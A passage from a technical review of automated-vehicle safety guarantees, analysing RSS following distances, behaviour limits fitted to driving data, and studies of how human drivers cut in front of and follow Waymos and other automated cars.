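Here $\epsilon$ is the accepted rate and $u$ = 1.18 m/s² is the value that the hardest tenth of the events exceed. Those events occur $r$ = 2.06 times an hour, and the fitted curve has a scale $s$ = 0.36 m/s² and a shape $k$ = 0.051. For one excess in a million hours, the formula gives an average of about 9 m/s². But the curve is fitted to only about 130 events from 63 hours of driving, which is too little data to determine such a rare value. If $k$ is off by one standard error, roughly 0.09, the answer becomes about 5 or about 19 m/s².

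The results for cut-ins show that behaviour can be foreseeable but improper. On this evidence, about once in ten hours a vehicle will cut in less than 3.1 metres ahead, or at under 70% of the ego vehicle's speed. At an accepted rate of once in 100 hours, the gap shrinks to 90 centimetres. Under RSS, the other driver would usually be to blame for such a cut-in, but the ego vehicle should still allow for it.

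*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) gives values for some of the symbols in IEEE 2846. The researchers used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen and took the highest value in each scenario as the limit. In 328 cases of one vehicle driving behind another, the front vehicle never braked harder than 2.01 m/s². With that limit, the ego vehicle in the running example could follow one metre behind the front car at 72 km/h. The maximum of a small sample is a poor limit because a longer recording could raise it but not lower it.

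In their data, vehicles accelerated sideways at up to 1.18 m/s², nearly six times Intel's assumed limit of 0.2 m/s². But their sideways speed never rose above 0.31 m/s, which is less than the 0.4 m/s a car could reach in two seconds under Intel's limit. The sharp movements must have been brief, so the half-metre margin may still be enough.

For pedestrians crossing the road, the highest speed was 8.24 m/s, four times the default in the set-based software. That could be a sprint or a tracking error, and someone should look at the video before using the number.

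### Fitting RSS to human driving

Other researchers have adjusted the whole RSS model to recordings of ordinary drivers. *Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used 200 cut-ins from a naturalistic driving study in Shanghai. In each cut-in, the vehicles came within three seconds of colliding at their current speeds. The researchers recreated the events in a simulator and replaced the human driver with adaptive cruise control that followed RSS. On average, the time to collision was 2.86 seconds longer than with the human driver and 0.94 seconds longer than with cruise control without RSS.

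Hassanin, Wang and Wu (2021), in *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios*, used 6,146 car-following episodes from the same Shanghai study, 223 of them safety-critical. Even with a modified, less conservative distance, RSS made 88% of the critical events less severe, and the average shortest time to collision rose from about 1.6 seconds to between 3.4 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the controller. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) also describes the original RSS distance as overly conservative and modifies it.

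Both sets of results are good evidence that a car following RSS would handle these situations better than the human drivers did. They do not show how often front drivers brake harder than the limit, and a conditional guarantee depends on that rate. Shortening the distance because it looks excessive in 6,146 episodes is also risky, because the distance is meant to cover extreme braking that may not occur in any of them.

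In *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021) tried to compensate for the shortage of dangerous events by fitting the limits to safe and safety-critical driving together. They evaluated their optimisation method on recordings from Los Angeles.

In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) used the RSS distance to identify dangerous moments in drone recordings of German motorways. They set the front car's braking limit at 8 m/s² and chose the following car's braking so that the distance matched the half-the-speedometer rule. The model is therefore based on the distance drivers are supposed to keep, which many of them do not.

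### How often drivers break the limits

Hard braking is rare. In the Munich drives, motor vehicles exceeded the 8 m/s² limit in only 0.03% of the checks.

Drivers break the rules on distance much more often. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) checked recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China against a formal safe distance, with a reaction time of one second. German drivers were too close about 8% of the time. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind.

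This matters for set-based prediction, because the Munich drives did not test its assumption that merging drivers leave the ego vehicle a safe distance. By default the software uses the same reaction time, so if its formula gives similar distances, the assumption could fail in roughly a quarter of lane changes in such traffic. The guarantee would not cover those lane changes, although most would cause no crash because the merging driver seldom brakes hard straight afterwards.

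Tailgating also makes assumptions about traffic behind the ego vehicle less reliable. *Distance-related behaviour on motorways*, by the German insurers' accident research group UDV, reports that insufficient distance rose from 20% to 30% of recorded driving errors on German motorways between 2010 and 2022.

Speeding is common but usually slight. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed 4.4 million data points and found that drivers kept to the speed limit a little over 60% of the time and seldom exceeded it by more than 25%. The set-based software allows for speeds up to 20% over the limit, which is about right as a starting value but too low as a strict bound.

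### Different roads, tyres and brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) argues that no fixed set of limits can suit every road and vehicle. Owners fit better brakes and tyres, and some tyres grip well enough to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²). Slopes, bends and ice can reduce how hard a vehicle can brake. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, is on ice.

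They calculated RSS distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under many combinations of braking power. The results run from 1.4 to 727 metres. This is part of their table, with braking in g:

| Front car's braking | Ego vehicle: 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | Ego vehicle: 0.3–0.4 g | Ego vehicle: 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 m | 68.2 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m |
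| Over 1 g | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m |

The bottom row has no upper limit on the front car's braking, and its figures are the same as for an instant stop.

A car that always allowed for the worst case would need more than half a kilometre of clear road, even on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, each with its own limits and proof. The car estimates which region it is in and switches as conditions change. The proof for each region is exact, and the uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right region.

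Intel paid for this research and employed Weast, which makes the criticism more credible but the remedy less independent. The remedy addresses most of the problem, because most of the variation in the table comes from the ego vehicle's own grip, which a car can estimate from the weather, the map and its brakes. It helps less with the front car, because the ego vehicle cannot inspect that car's tyres or driver. On a good road, uncertainty about the front car accounts for the difference between 40 and 72 metres.

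*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends limits below the physical maximum by arguing that a more cautious car would hold up traffic. This is a good argument for having some limit but a weak one for choosing 8 m/s², because allowing for 10 m/s² adds only five metres in the running example.

### Whose behaviour the data describe

A person drove the recording car in the TNO study, and the Shanghai study also followed human drivers. An engineer who uses their figures for an automated vehicle assumes that other road users behave the same way around it as they do around a human-driven car.

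The speeding figures above come from Waymo's open data, which the company's own cars recorded. The same analysis covers 14.3 million data points on following distance, and only just over half of the drivers strictly kept the required gap. All these drivers were near a Waymo, and it is unclear whether it affected their driving because the data include no comparable recordings of the same streets without one. The recordings date from 2022 or earlier, before Waymo made its cars more assertive.

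Under IEEE's definition, developers can act before they have such a comparison, because a rate of occurrence may be credible without having been measured. So taking a Waymo's turn at a stop sign could count as reasonably foreseeable behavior by other drivers. To reuse a measured limit, an engineer needs to know where and when the recordings were made, whether automated vehicles were present, and which driving policy those vehicles followed.

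## Measuring whether people behave differently around automated vehicles

To find out whether a limit measured around human drivers also holds around an automated car, researchers have to compare how people behave around each. Ideally they would send both along the same road, at the same speed and in the same traffic, so that only the driver differs. They would also watch the same people for months, because a single encounter with an automated car gives people little chance to learn how it behaves.

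No study so far comes close to all of this. Experimenters can hold nearly everything constant, but they have mostly tested a few dozen people for an hour or two. Recordings from real streets contain thousands of drivers, but there the automated car differs from the cars around it in how it looks, how it drives and possibly which lanes it uses, all at once.

### Cut-ins in front of a Waymo

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses public recordings from Waymo's cars. The cars track every vehicle around them, so the same nine-second clips show people merging in front of the Waymo and in front of each other. In 25,906 clips from highways and main roads, the researchers' software found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles. It measured the bumper-to-bumper gap when the merging vehicle crossed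 into the lane.

| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap if the vehicle behind was doing 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap of 5–10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the merging vehicle | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

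The two-metre difference in the median gap is far too large to be chance in samples of this size, but the effect is modest. If you picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the gap in front of the Waymo would be shorter about 57% of the time. Merging vehicles were going faster in front of the Waymo, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 291 and 1,007 cut-ins at similar speeds. The difference shrank only slightly, to 1.74 metres.

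In the rest of the table, gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo, where gaps clustered between 5 and 10 metres. This doesn't fit a simple explanation in which drivers squeeze in front of Waymos, because if everyone had left two metres less room, the shortest gaps would have been more common. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking prevents the most extreme cases. It may also matter that all Waymos keep their distance in much the same way, while human drivers range from tailgating to leaving very large gaps.

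The merging vehicle was also usually faster than the Waymo, so the gap was growing. A speed difference of 6.9 km/h lengthens the gap by almost two metres a second. If both groups of merging drivers kept their speed advantage, the gap in front of the Waymo would be as long as the gap in front of human drivers after a little over two seconds. The gap in front of the Waymo was closing in only 61 of the 706 cases. In those cases, the median time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was 10.2 seconds, compared with 8.3 seconds in front of human drivers. This difference was not statistically significant, though with 61 cases the test could easily have missed a real difference.

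Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It treats the larger speed difference as a faster approach to the Waymo, and one passage describes the Waymo as the faster vehicle, which contradicts the medians. The median smallest distance during the manoeuvre is 12.1 metres in front of the Waymo. This is longer than the median gap at entry, which is impossible if the researchers measured both as they describe. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely more than the software's half-second minimum, so some of the events may be tracking noise. The same software processed both groups, so these problems do not necessarily explain the difference between them, but an engineer should check the recordings before using the 7.58-metre figure in a safety case.

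### What else could shorten the gap

The two groups of cut-ins come from the same clips but happened in different situations. A cut-in counted as human-to-human if it happened anywhere within 75 metres of the Waymo, perhaps in another lane with denser traffic. Cut-ins in front of the Waymo were concentrated at highway speeds, while human-to-human cut-ins were spread over a wider range of city driving. Matching on speed removes only part of this difference.

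The Waymo also tends to leave a longer gap ahead of it than the human drivers around it do, which gives other drivers openings they would not otherwise have. The recordings cannot show how the same drivers would have used the same opening in front of a person. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the longer gap from what drivers intend.

The study also doesn't show whether people cut in on Waymos more often. There were 4.5 times as many cut-ins in front of human-driven vehicles as in front of Waymos. The researchers link this to the Waymo's larger following gap, which they say offers fewer opportunities to cut in. That seems backwards, since a larger gap is easier to enter. The more likely reason is that each clip contains one Waymo and many other vehicles. Comparing rates would require counting cut-ins per vehicle per hour.

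An engineer doesn't need to know the cause to use the distribution as a record of the gaps this car met on these roads, or to follow the paper's recommendation that planners add at least two metres of margin when a vehicle in the next lane might merge. But the cause matters for predicting what will happen after the car's appearance or driving changes.

### Following an automated car

Researchers have studied car-following for longer than cut-ins. They usually measure the *time headway*, which is how many seconds the follower needs to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. A gap of 30 metres at 20 m/s is a headway of 1.5 seconds.

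*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) summarises three earlier field tests, all very small. In Rahmati and co-authors' test (2019), nine American drivers kept shorter headways and drove more smoothly behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one. But Alhuraish and colleagues describe the same drivers as varying their speed more, so the finding on headways is safer to rely on. Nine drivers in a second American test also kept slightly shorter headways.

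In the third test, with ten drivers in China, those who believed in the technology followed the automated car more closely than a human-driven car, sceptics stayed further back, and neutral drivers did not change their distance. A group with equal numbers of believers and sceptics could therefore show no average effect even if every driver in it had changed their following distance.

Wen, Jian and He (2023), in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, argue that simulations and field experiments simplify real traffic and may give biased results. Recordings from automated cars avoid that problem. In an earlier study of Waymo's data, Wen and co-authors found that people kept shorter headways behind the Waymo car than behind human drivers. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*, prepared a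 similar comparison from recordings by the ride-hailing company Lyft. Their data include about 29,000 stretches of people following an automated car and 42,000 of people following another human driver.

Headways are shorter behind the automated cars in the Lyft data as well, but *Beyond behavioural change* finds three reasons for this that do not require drivers to have changed their habits:

- The recordings caught the two groups in different states of driving.
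- Human leaders vary more in how they drive than automated ones do.
- Automated cars have a different driving style, and the follower's headway depends on what the leader does.

A made-up example illustrates the first of these. Suppose every driver keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds when cruising and 2.5 seconds when pulling away. If drivers are cruising in 80% of the recordings behind automated cars but only 50% of those behind human-driven cars, and pulling away in the rest, the average headways are 1.7 and 2.0 seconds, even though drivers behave identically behind both.

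The study used simulation and subsets of the data, and found that all three mechanisms contributed to the difference. Drivers may also have changed their habits, but a shorter average headway is not enough to show that they did.

### Changing the label but not the driving

Soni and colleagues removed most of these problems by using the same car and driver in both conditions. Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet, straight road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands, where they repeatedly met a Toyota Prius driven by a professional. The Prius was an ordinary car in some runs, while in others it carried a fake laser scanner and a sticker saying "Self-driving", and the driver held the wheel low, where his hands were hard to see.

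The participants first waited beside the road while the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered a hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out. They judged smaller gaps acceptable when the car appeared automated (p = 0.001). Next they followed the Prius for about a kilometre, and the label made no difference to their headway (p = 0.72). Half of them kept a longer headway behind the "automated" car and half a shorter one. Last, they overtook the Prius. They moved back in with a shorter headway in front of the "automated" car, but the label did not affect how long they took to overtake, how much room they left at the side or how much faster than the Prius they drove.

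The effects appeared only where the Prius would end up behind the participant. Soni and colleagues infer that people rely more on a car to keep a safe distance when they believe it is automated, but do not take more risks when they have to keep the distance themselves. This inference is plausible and is the most useful idea in the study. The null result for following is weaker than it looks because each position sensor could be off by 4 metres, or about a quarter of a second at that speed. Alhuraish and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of shorter following headways, but it did not find them.

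Before the last three runs with the "automated" car, the participants read a short text about it. Those who read that it drove very safely and predicted others accurately then accepted an average gap of 7.6 seconds, down from 8.8. The average barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds, among those who read that it sometimes misjudged its surroundings. The groups' averages already differed by about two seconds before they read anything, so the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. All these gaps were also comfortable (7.6 seconds at 40 km/h is 84 metres), and the participants didn't actually have to pull out.

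The participants were mostly highly educated men in technical fields. The researchers had shown them how to recognise the "automated" car, and the participants knew that a person was inside. Drivers who notice an automated car for themselves, or who meet an empty one, may respond differently.

### Changing the driving but not the label

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) did nearly the reverse in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*. Twenty people drove in pairs in a virtual-reality simulator, where a slip road joins a highway. They believed they were always meeting each other, but in half of the trials a well-known algorithm controlled the other car. The algorithm plans its movements by predicting how a person will react to them.

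When the participants were the ones merging, they appear to have gone ahead of the automated car less often than ahead of a person (p = 0.024), although the wording of the result leaves some doubt about the direction of the difference. There were 11 collisions with the automated car and 3 between people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants spent more time looking at the automated car and less often felt safe by the end of an encounter with it.

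The cars had different colours, and 13 of the 20 participants noticed that cars of some colours drove differently. Several called the automated ones unpredictable or aggressive. Five participants said they responded by taking the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead, and seven said they became more careful.

People can therefore adapt to how a car drives without knowing that it is automated, and a car that is hard to predict may make them yield instead of pushing in. The result applies to this algorithm as tuned for this simulator, and is probably weak evidence about how people behave around a Waymo. The simulator also had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to see the other car, and some grew tired of it.

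### Following different vehicles

Headways can change as automated vehicles become more common without drivers having adapted. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 63 drivers in a simulator. Each drove along a motorway up to four times, in random order, with automated trucks making up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the software-generated vehicles.

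The share of following time that people spent at a headway under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% with the fewest trucks to 18.1% with the most. But when there were more trucks, people also spent much more time behind them, where they kept longer gaps.

| | 20% trucks | 80% trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of following time spent behind a truck | 7.8% | 47.6% |
| Headway under 1.5 s, all vehicles | 28.5% | 18.1% |
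| Headway under 1.5 s, behind a car | 29.4% | 24.6% |
| Headway under 1.5 s, behind a truck | 16.0% | 11.7% |

Chen and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the whole effect came from the change in whom people followed. Their reason is that the changes behind cars and behind trucks were not statistically significant. Across drives with both kinds of leader, people kept such short headways for about 28% of the time they spent behind cars and 13% of the time they spent behind trucks. If those rates had stayed fixed, the change in the mix of cars and trucks would have lowered the overall share of time at short headways by about six percentage points, but it fell by ten. The remaining four points may be noise or a change in behaviour that 63 drivers were too few to confirm.

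The experiment had no human-driven trucks, so it cannot separate the effect of automation from that of size. Earlier studies on real roads found that people followed trucks and vans more closely than cars, the opposite of what happened here. The simulator may partly explain this, since people tend to misjudge distances in a virtual-reality headset. Participants also touched the vehicle ahead about once every 60 kilometres, far more often than drivers do on a real motorway.

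The method is still worth copying. Anyone who finds that headways changed after automated vehicles arrived should first work out how much of the change comes from people following different vehicles.

### Exploitation, recalibration and imitation

Researchers who find a change in behaviour explain it in three main ways. In *exploitation*, a driver takes a gap or a turn because the automated car will give way. In *recalibration*, the driver has learned that the car brakes smoothly and reliably, and correctly concludes that a smaller gap is safe enough. In *imitation*, the driver sees automated vehicles travelling close together and starts to leave shorter gaps behind any vehicle.

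Riley Rojas habitually takes a Waymo's turn at stop signs, which is a clear case of exploitation but only an anecdote. Soni and colleagues think their results point the same way, and game theory predicts that people will exploit a car that always yields. Drivers in a hurry have the most to gain from this, and another simulator study, which Soni and colleagues cite, found that 17 drivers under time pressure were more likely to pull out in front of an automated car than in front of a human-driven one.

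Alhuraish and colleagues consider both exploitation and recalibration possible. They interpret the larger speed difference as a sign of exploitation, reasoning that drivers rush at the Waymo and expect it to make room. But a merging car that is faster than the Waymo is pulling away from it, so the Waymo has less need to slow down. Within two seconds of a cut-in, the Waymo slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers. Merging drivers may have forced it to brake, or it may just restore its following distance more promptly than a person would.

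The evidence for imitation comes from simulators. In *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation*, participants kept shorter headways, drove at a steadier speed and set off faster at traffic lights as the share of automated vehicles rose. The paper's term for this is social contagion. In *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles*, Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues (2021) tested 51 drivers on a simulated motorway. When one lane was reserved for groups of automated cars, the drivers accepted gaps up to 12.7% shorter at on-ramps than in the other conditions. Imitation could explain this, but so could having one fewer lane to merge into.

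Chen and colleagues found no sign of imitation, perhaps because their trucks were set to stay three seconds apart, which left no short gaps to copy. Their participants did follow more closely from one drive to the next, by 0.13 seconds on average, regardless of the share of trucks. In an experiment that raised the share step by step, this practice effect would have looked like imitation.

The three explanations make different predictions, which suitable data could test:

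| Observation | Exploitation | Recalibration | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in front of an automated car with no visible markings | return to normal | stay short once people have seen it drive | stay short |
| Gaps in front of a person who drives just as smoothly | stay normal | become short | become short if people have seen others drive close together |
| Gaps in front of ordinary drivers | unchanged | unchanged | become shorter |
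| Braking that a cut-in forces on the car behind | harder | no harder than before | harder if that driver reacts no faster than before |

A single experiment would cover the first two rows if it changed the driving with the markings hidden, and showed the markings with the driving unchanged. Chen and colleagues describe a simulator study by Reddy and co-authors that varied both the type of the vehicle ahead and its driving style, and found shorter headways behind automated vehicles. The same design would suit cut-ins, where the person behind has to brake. Covering the third row requires recordings of human-driven traffic from before and after automated cars arrived.

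Soni and colleagues' result has more than one possible explanation. The Prius drove the same way in every run, so participants cannot have been responding to smoother driving. They may have meant to take advantage of the "automated" car, or they may have trusted a technology they had read about. Participants who reported more trust in the "automated" car accepted smaller gaps in front of it, which fits either explanation. Interviews could help, but people may not know why they accept one gap and refuse another, or may not want to admit it.

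People also need time to learn how a car drives. Soni's participants met the "automated" car six times at most, and Chen's sessions lasted about an hour. The Waymo clips do not show whether a merging driver had met a Waymo before. The Dutch experiment gives one hint of learning. Participants who settled in behind the "automated" car before overtaking it left a shorter headway afterwards with each encounter. Repeated encounters with a human driver might have had the same effect. To measure adaptation properly, researchers would have to follow the same drivers for months in a city where automated cars are common.

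### When the company changes the car

While researchers were measuring how people respond to cautious automated cars, Waymo made its cars more assertive. It told Bindley in 2025 that it did this because the cars were disrupting traffic. It did not cite people taking advantage of the cars, so the change has not been shown to be a response to exploitation. But the change does affect what other people can expect from the cars, and Marc Schreiber's surprise at the crosswalk is one anecdotal example.

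The cut-in study, published in May 2026, uses a dataset that Waymo introduced in 2021. The 706 drivers were therefore merging in front of an older, more passive Waymo, when few people had encountered one. Drivers may now leave more room because the car yields less readily, or less room because they are used to it, but the published figures don't show which.

Waymo could probably use its own records to measure whether people responded to its new driving style, because its cars track the vehicles around them. It would compare the gaps people left in front of its cars on the same streets before and after the change, then subtract any change in the gaps they left in front of human drivers over the same period. Suppose the median gap in front of a Waymo had grown from 7.6 to 8.6 metres, and the one in front of human drivers from 9.6 to 9.8. The new driving style would then account for about 0.8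 metres, provided nothing else had changed that affected only the Waymos. If the gap had grown gradually over several months, its rate of growth would also show how fast people learn.

A more assertive Waymo may also follow the car ahead more closely, which leaves less space to merge into. That alone could change the gaps, even if people were just as willing to cut in. The comparison would therefore need measurements of the car's own driving. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) made such measurements in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, using Waymo's public data to compare how its cars and human drivers follow other vehicles.

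## Working out which guarantees survive a change in behaviour

When people start to drive differently around automated cars, some guarantees no longer hold because they assumed the old behaviour, while others are unaffected. An engineer can tell which guarantees are affected without knowing why people changed. If drivers leave shorter gaps in front of a Waymo, the same step of the proof may no longer hold whether they mean to exploit the car or trust its brakes.

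### Four questions

The procedure is to ask the following about each guarantee:

1. What are its premises, including those built into the model?
2. Could people make a premise false by choice?
3. Does the ego vehicle's conduct give them a reason to?
4. Which line of the proof uses the premise, and what remains proved without it?

A premise is *policy-invariant* if it stays true when the ego vehicle's driving policy changes. An engineer can usually treat a premise as policy-invariant if nobody can break it by choice, or if the ego vehicle gives nobody a reason to break it.

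Listing the assumptions behind a guarantee may be the hardest part. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, and report that most assumptions in the field are informal and scattered. They label assumptions about human behaviour separately from those about the environment and other agents. An assumed limit on how hard the car ahead brakes could go under either label, so someone searching a safety case only for "human behaviour" might miss it.

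Koopman and colleagues list events that would break the premises of the RSS following-distance proof. A boulder may stop the front car dead, the front car may slide backwards down an icy hill, or a truck may spill a load of slime eels on the road. Another vehicle may also cut in too close, or the front car may swerve aside to reveal a much slower one. Boulders, ice and spilled loads will be about as rare after automated cars arrive as before, because nobody chooses them. But drivers choose to cut in, and may do it more often in front of a car they expect to make room.

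### Five kinds of premise

| Premise | Example | Can people break it by choice? | Does the ego vehicle give them a reason? | What fails in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | The front car cannot brake harder than 12 m/s² | Hardly | No | Nothing |
| Legal duty | A merging driver leaves a safe distance | Yes | Yes, if it always makes room | The step that starts from a safe gap |
| Limit estimated from data | Drivers cut in at under 3.1 m only once in ten hours | Yes | Yes | The claim about how rarely the limit fails |
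| Intent model | A waiting driver will probably yield | Yes | Yes, if it always stops | The claim that the ego vehicle still has a way out |
| Probability statement | A person stays in the predicted region 95% of the time | Yes | Yes | The step from recorded people to the next one |

Whether an assumed braking limit is physical depends on its value. A driver with ordinary brakes can exceed 8 m/s² on purpose, perhaps to see what the automated car behind will do, so a proof with that limit relies on the driver's restraint. With a limit of 12 m/s², roughly the most that Intel says modern cars can manage, the proof relies almost entirely on the capabilities of tyres and brakes. Owners can fit better ones, but few will do so in response to how automated cars drive.

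Guarantees that rely on other road users meeting their legal duties are more exposed to a change in behaviour. Naumann and colleagues explain that set-based prediction leaves out behaviour for which the other road user would be solely responsible in an accident, such as cutting in too close or taking someone's turn at a stop sign. A driver who does either is outside the predicted set, so the ego vehicle has checked its path against the wrong region. Drivers already neglect these duties often. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind.

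Some duties should hold up better than others. A driver who enters the oncoming lane risks a head-on crash, and the ego vehicle's good brakes remove only part of that risk. When a driver cuts in, the vehicle behind mostly has to prevent the crash, so cutting in is much less risky if that vehicle brakes reliably. The Dutch experiment with the fake self-driving Prius fits this, since the label had an effect only where the Prius would end up behind the participant.

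A limit estimated from data comes with a claim about how often people exceed it. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception software, suggests that it may be reasonable to treat the frequency of certain conditions as independent of the automated system's design. Its examples include rain, for which engineers can ask a weather bureau, and the colours of vehicles, for which they can use sales figures. That is sensible for rain but not for cut-ins, whose frequency depends on how the car drives. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object to an earlier study that used drives by experienced humans to estimate how often situations arise, because this frequency cannot be independent of the automated system.

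In an intent model, a change in behaviour can alter how much a road user values an action. In the earlier side-road example, "go" had a value of −2 because it risked a crash, so its probability was 0.12 at $\beta = 1$. Suppose drivers learn that the ego vehicle always stops, which raises the value of "go" to +1. They now go with probability 0.73, but the software still predicts 0.12 and excludes "go". The ego vehicle can then be outside the computed unsafe region and still have no way to avoid a collision. The confidence estimate will fall once a driver pulls out, but that may be too late.

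### Probabilities that depend on the car

Probabilistic guarantees look safer because they already allow for some surprises. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses a method that works with any prediction software. The method takes recorded movements that the software was not trained on, measures how far each prediction missed, and sorts the misses by size. With 99 recordings, the 95th smallest miss is the radius of a circle around the predicted position that will contain the next person with a probability of at least 95%.

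The planner needs this for every step of a journey, so it divides the permitted 5% failure rate among the steps. With 20 steps, each may fail only 0.25% of the time, and the method needs at least 399 recordings to give a finite radius. If the ego vehicle can plan a path that stays clear of all these regions, it avoids a collision with at least 95% probability.

The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does need the next person to come from the same population as the recordings. Lindemann and colleagues therefore assume that nothing the ego vehicle does changes how others move. They consider this approximately true of a car that drives conservatively enough not to disturb pedestrians. That is plausible within one encounter, but over several months conservative driving may teach people that they can step out. If 12% of people then leave the predicted region,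 the true probability that a single prediction holds is 88%, but the calculation still gives 95% because it uses the old recordings.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) identifies the same weakness in earlier methods, which cannot account for people whose movements depend on those of the automated system. New recordings alone do not solve this problem, because they change the radius, which changes how the car drives and may in turn change how people behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this feedback loop and proposes a way to update the policy while keeping a guarantee.

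### A cut-in, step by step

In the Waymo recordings, cars that cut in front of the Waymo had a median speed of 51.7 km/h (14.36 m/s) and a median speed advantage of 6.9 km/h. A worked example can use the difference between the two, 44.8 km/h (12.44 m/s), as the ego vehicle's speed. This is only a typical value, since a difference between medians may not match any real encounter.

With the limits of the running example (a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the car ahead), the RSS distance is

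$$6.22 + 0.25 + \frac{13.44^2}{2\cdot 6} - \frac{14.36^2}{2\cdot 8} \approx 8.6 \text{ m}$$

Alhuraish and colleagues found that, at similar speeds, the median gap was 9.25 metres in front of human drivers and 7.51 metres in front of the Waymo. Only the longer gap is safe under these limits.

If the entering driver leaves a gap of 7.51 metres and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle has 20.4 metres in which to stop. In the worst case, it accelerates during its response time, then brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 21.5 metres, so it hits the other car at 3.7 m/s (about 13 km/h). If it holds its speed during the response time instead, it stops with more than a metre to spare. If the entering driver does not brake, their faster car pulls away and the gap is safe again after 0.6 seconds. The proof therefore no longer rules out a crash, although an unsafe gap seldom leads to one.

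The limits are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Limits | Required gap | 9.25 m | 7.51 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 8.6 m | safe | unsafe |
| Same, but the ego vehicle brakes at 7 m/s² | 6.5 m | safe | safe |
| Same, but the entering car may brake at 10 m/s² | 11.2 m | unsafe | unsafe |
| Limits that Reimann and colleagues used for German motorways | 15.4 m | unsafe | unsafe |

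Reimann and colleagues let the following car accelerate at up to 5 m/s² during a response time of 0.6 seconds, which is why the distance is much longer. The example shows that a difference of less than two metres can decide whether a premise holds. The first row does not support the conclusion that drivers leave safe gaps in front of people and unsafe ones in front of Waymos.

The single-lane proof assumes that no third vehicle enters the gap, and a cut-in breaks that assumption. The proof relies on the gap shrinking gradually, so that the ego vehicle starts to respond at the moment the gap stops being safe. A cut-in creates a new gap that is already too short, so the ego vehicle can do everything the proof requires and still hit the car in front.

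### Who is to blame for the cut-in

In the full version of RSS, the required response depends on which gap became unsafe last. The entering car is faster than the ego vehicle, so it was even closer lengthwise a moment earlier, while still in its own lane. The lengthwise gap was therefore already unsafe when the sideways gap became unsafe, so the entering driver has to stop moving sideways. A driver who continues into the lane breaks the rule and is responsible if the cars collide.

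By the same reasoning, the driver who left 9.25 metres may have broken the rule too. That gap would have been too short until about 0.3 seconds before the measurement, and the sideways gap may have become unsafe before then. Checking this properly would require data from the whole lane change.

The ego vehicle stays free of blame only if it also tries to avoid the collision. With a gap of 7.51 metres, it can stop about a metre short by braking at 7 m/s² instead of 6. If it brakes at only 6 m/s² and hits the other car, it has failed in its duty to avoid the collision if it can. With a gap under about 4.9 metres, preventing the worst case by braking alone would require more than the braking limit of 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle also has no room to swerve, it may hit the other car and still not be responsible.

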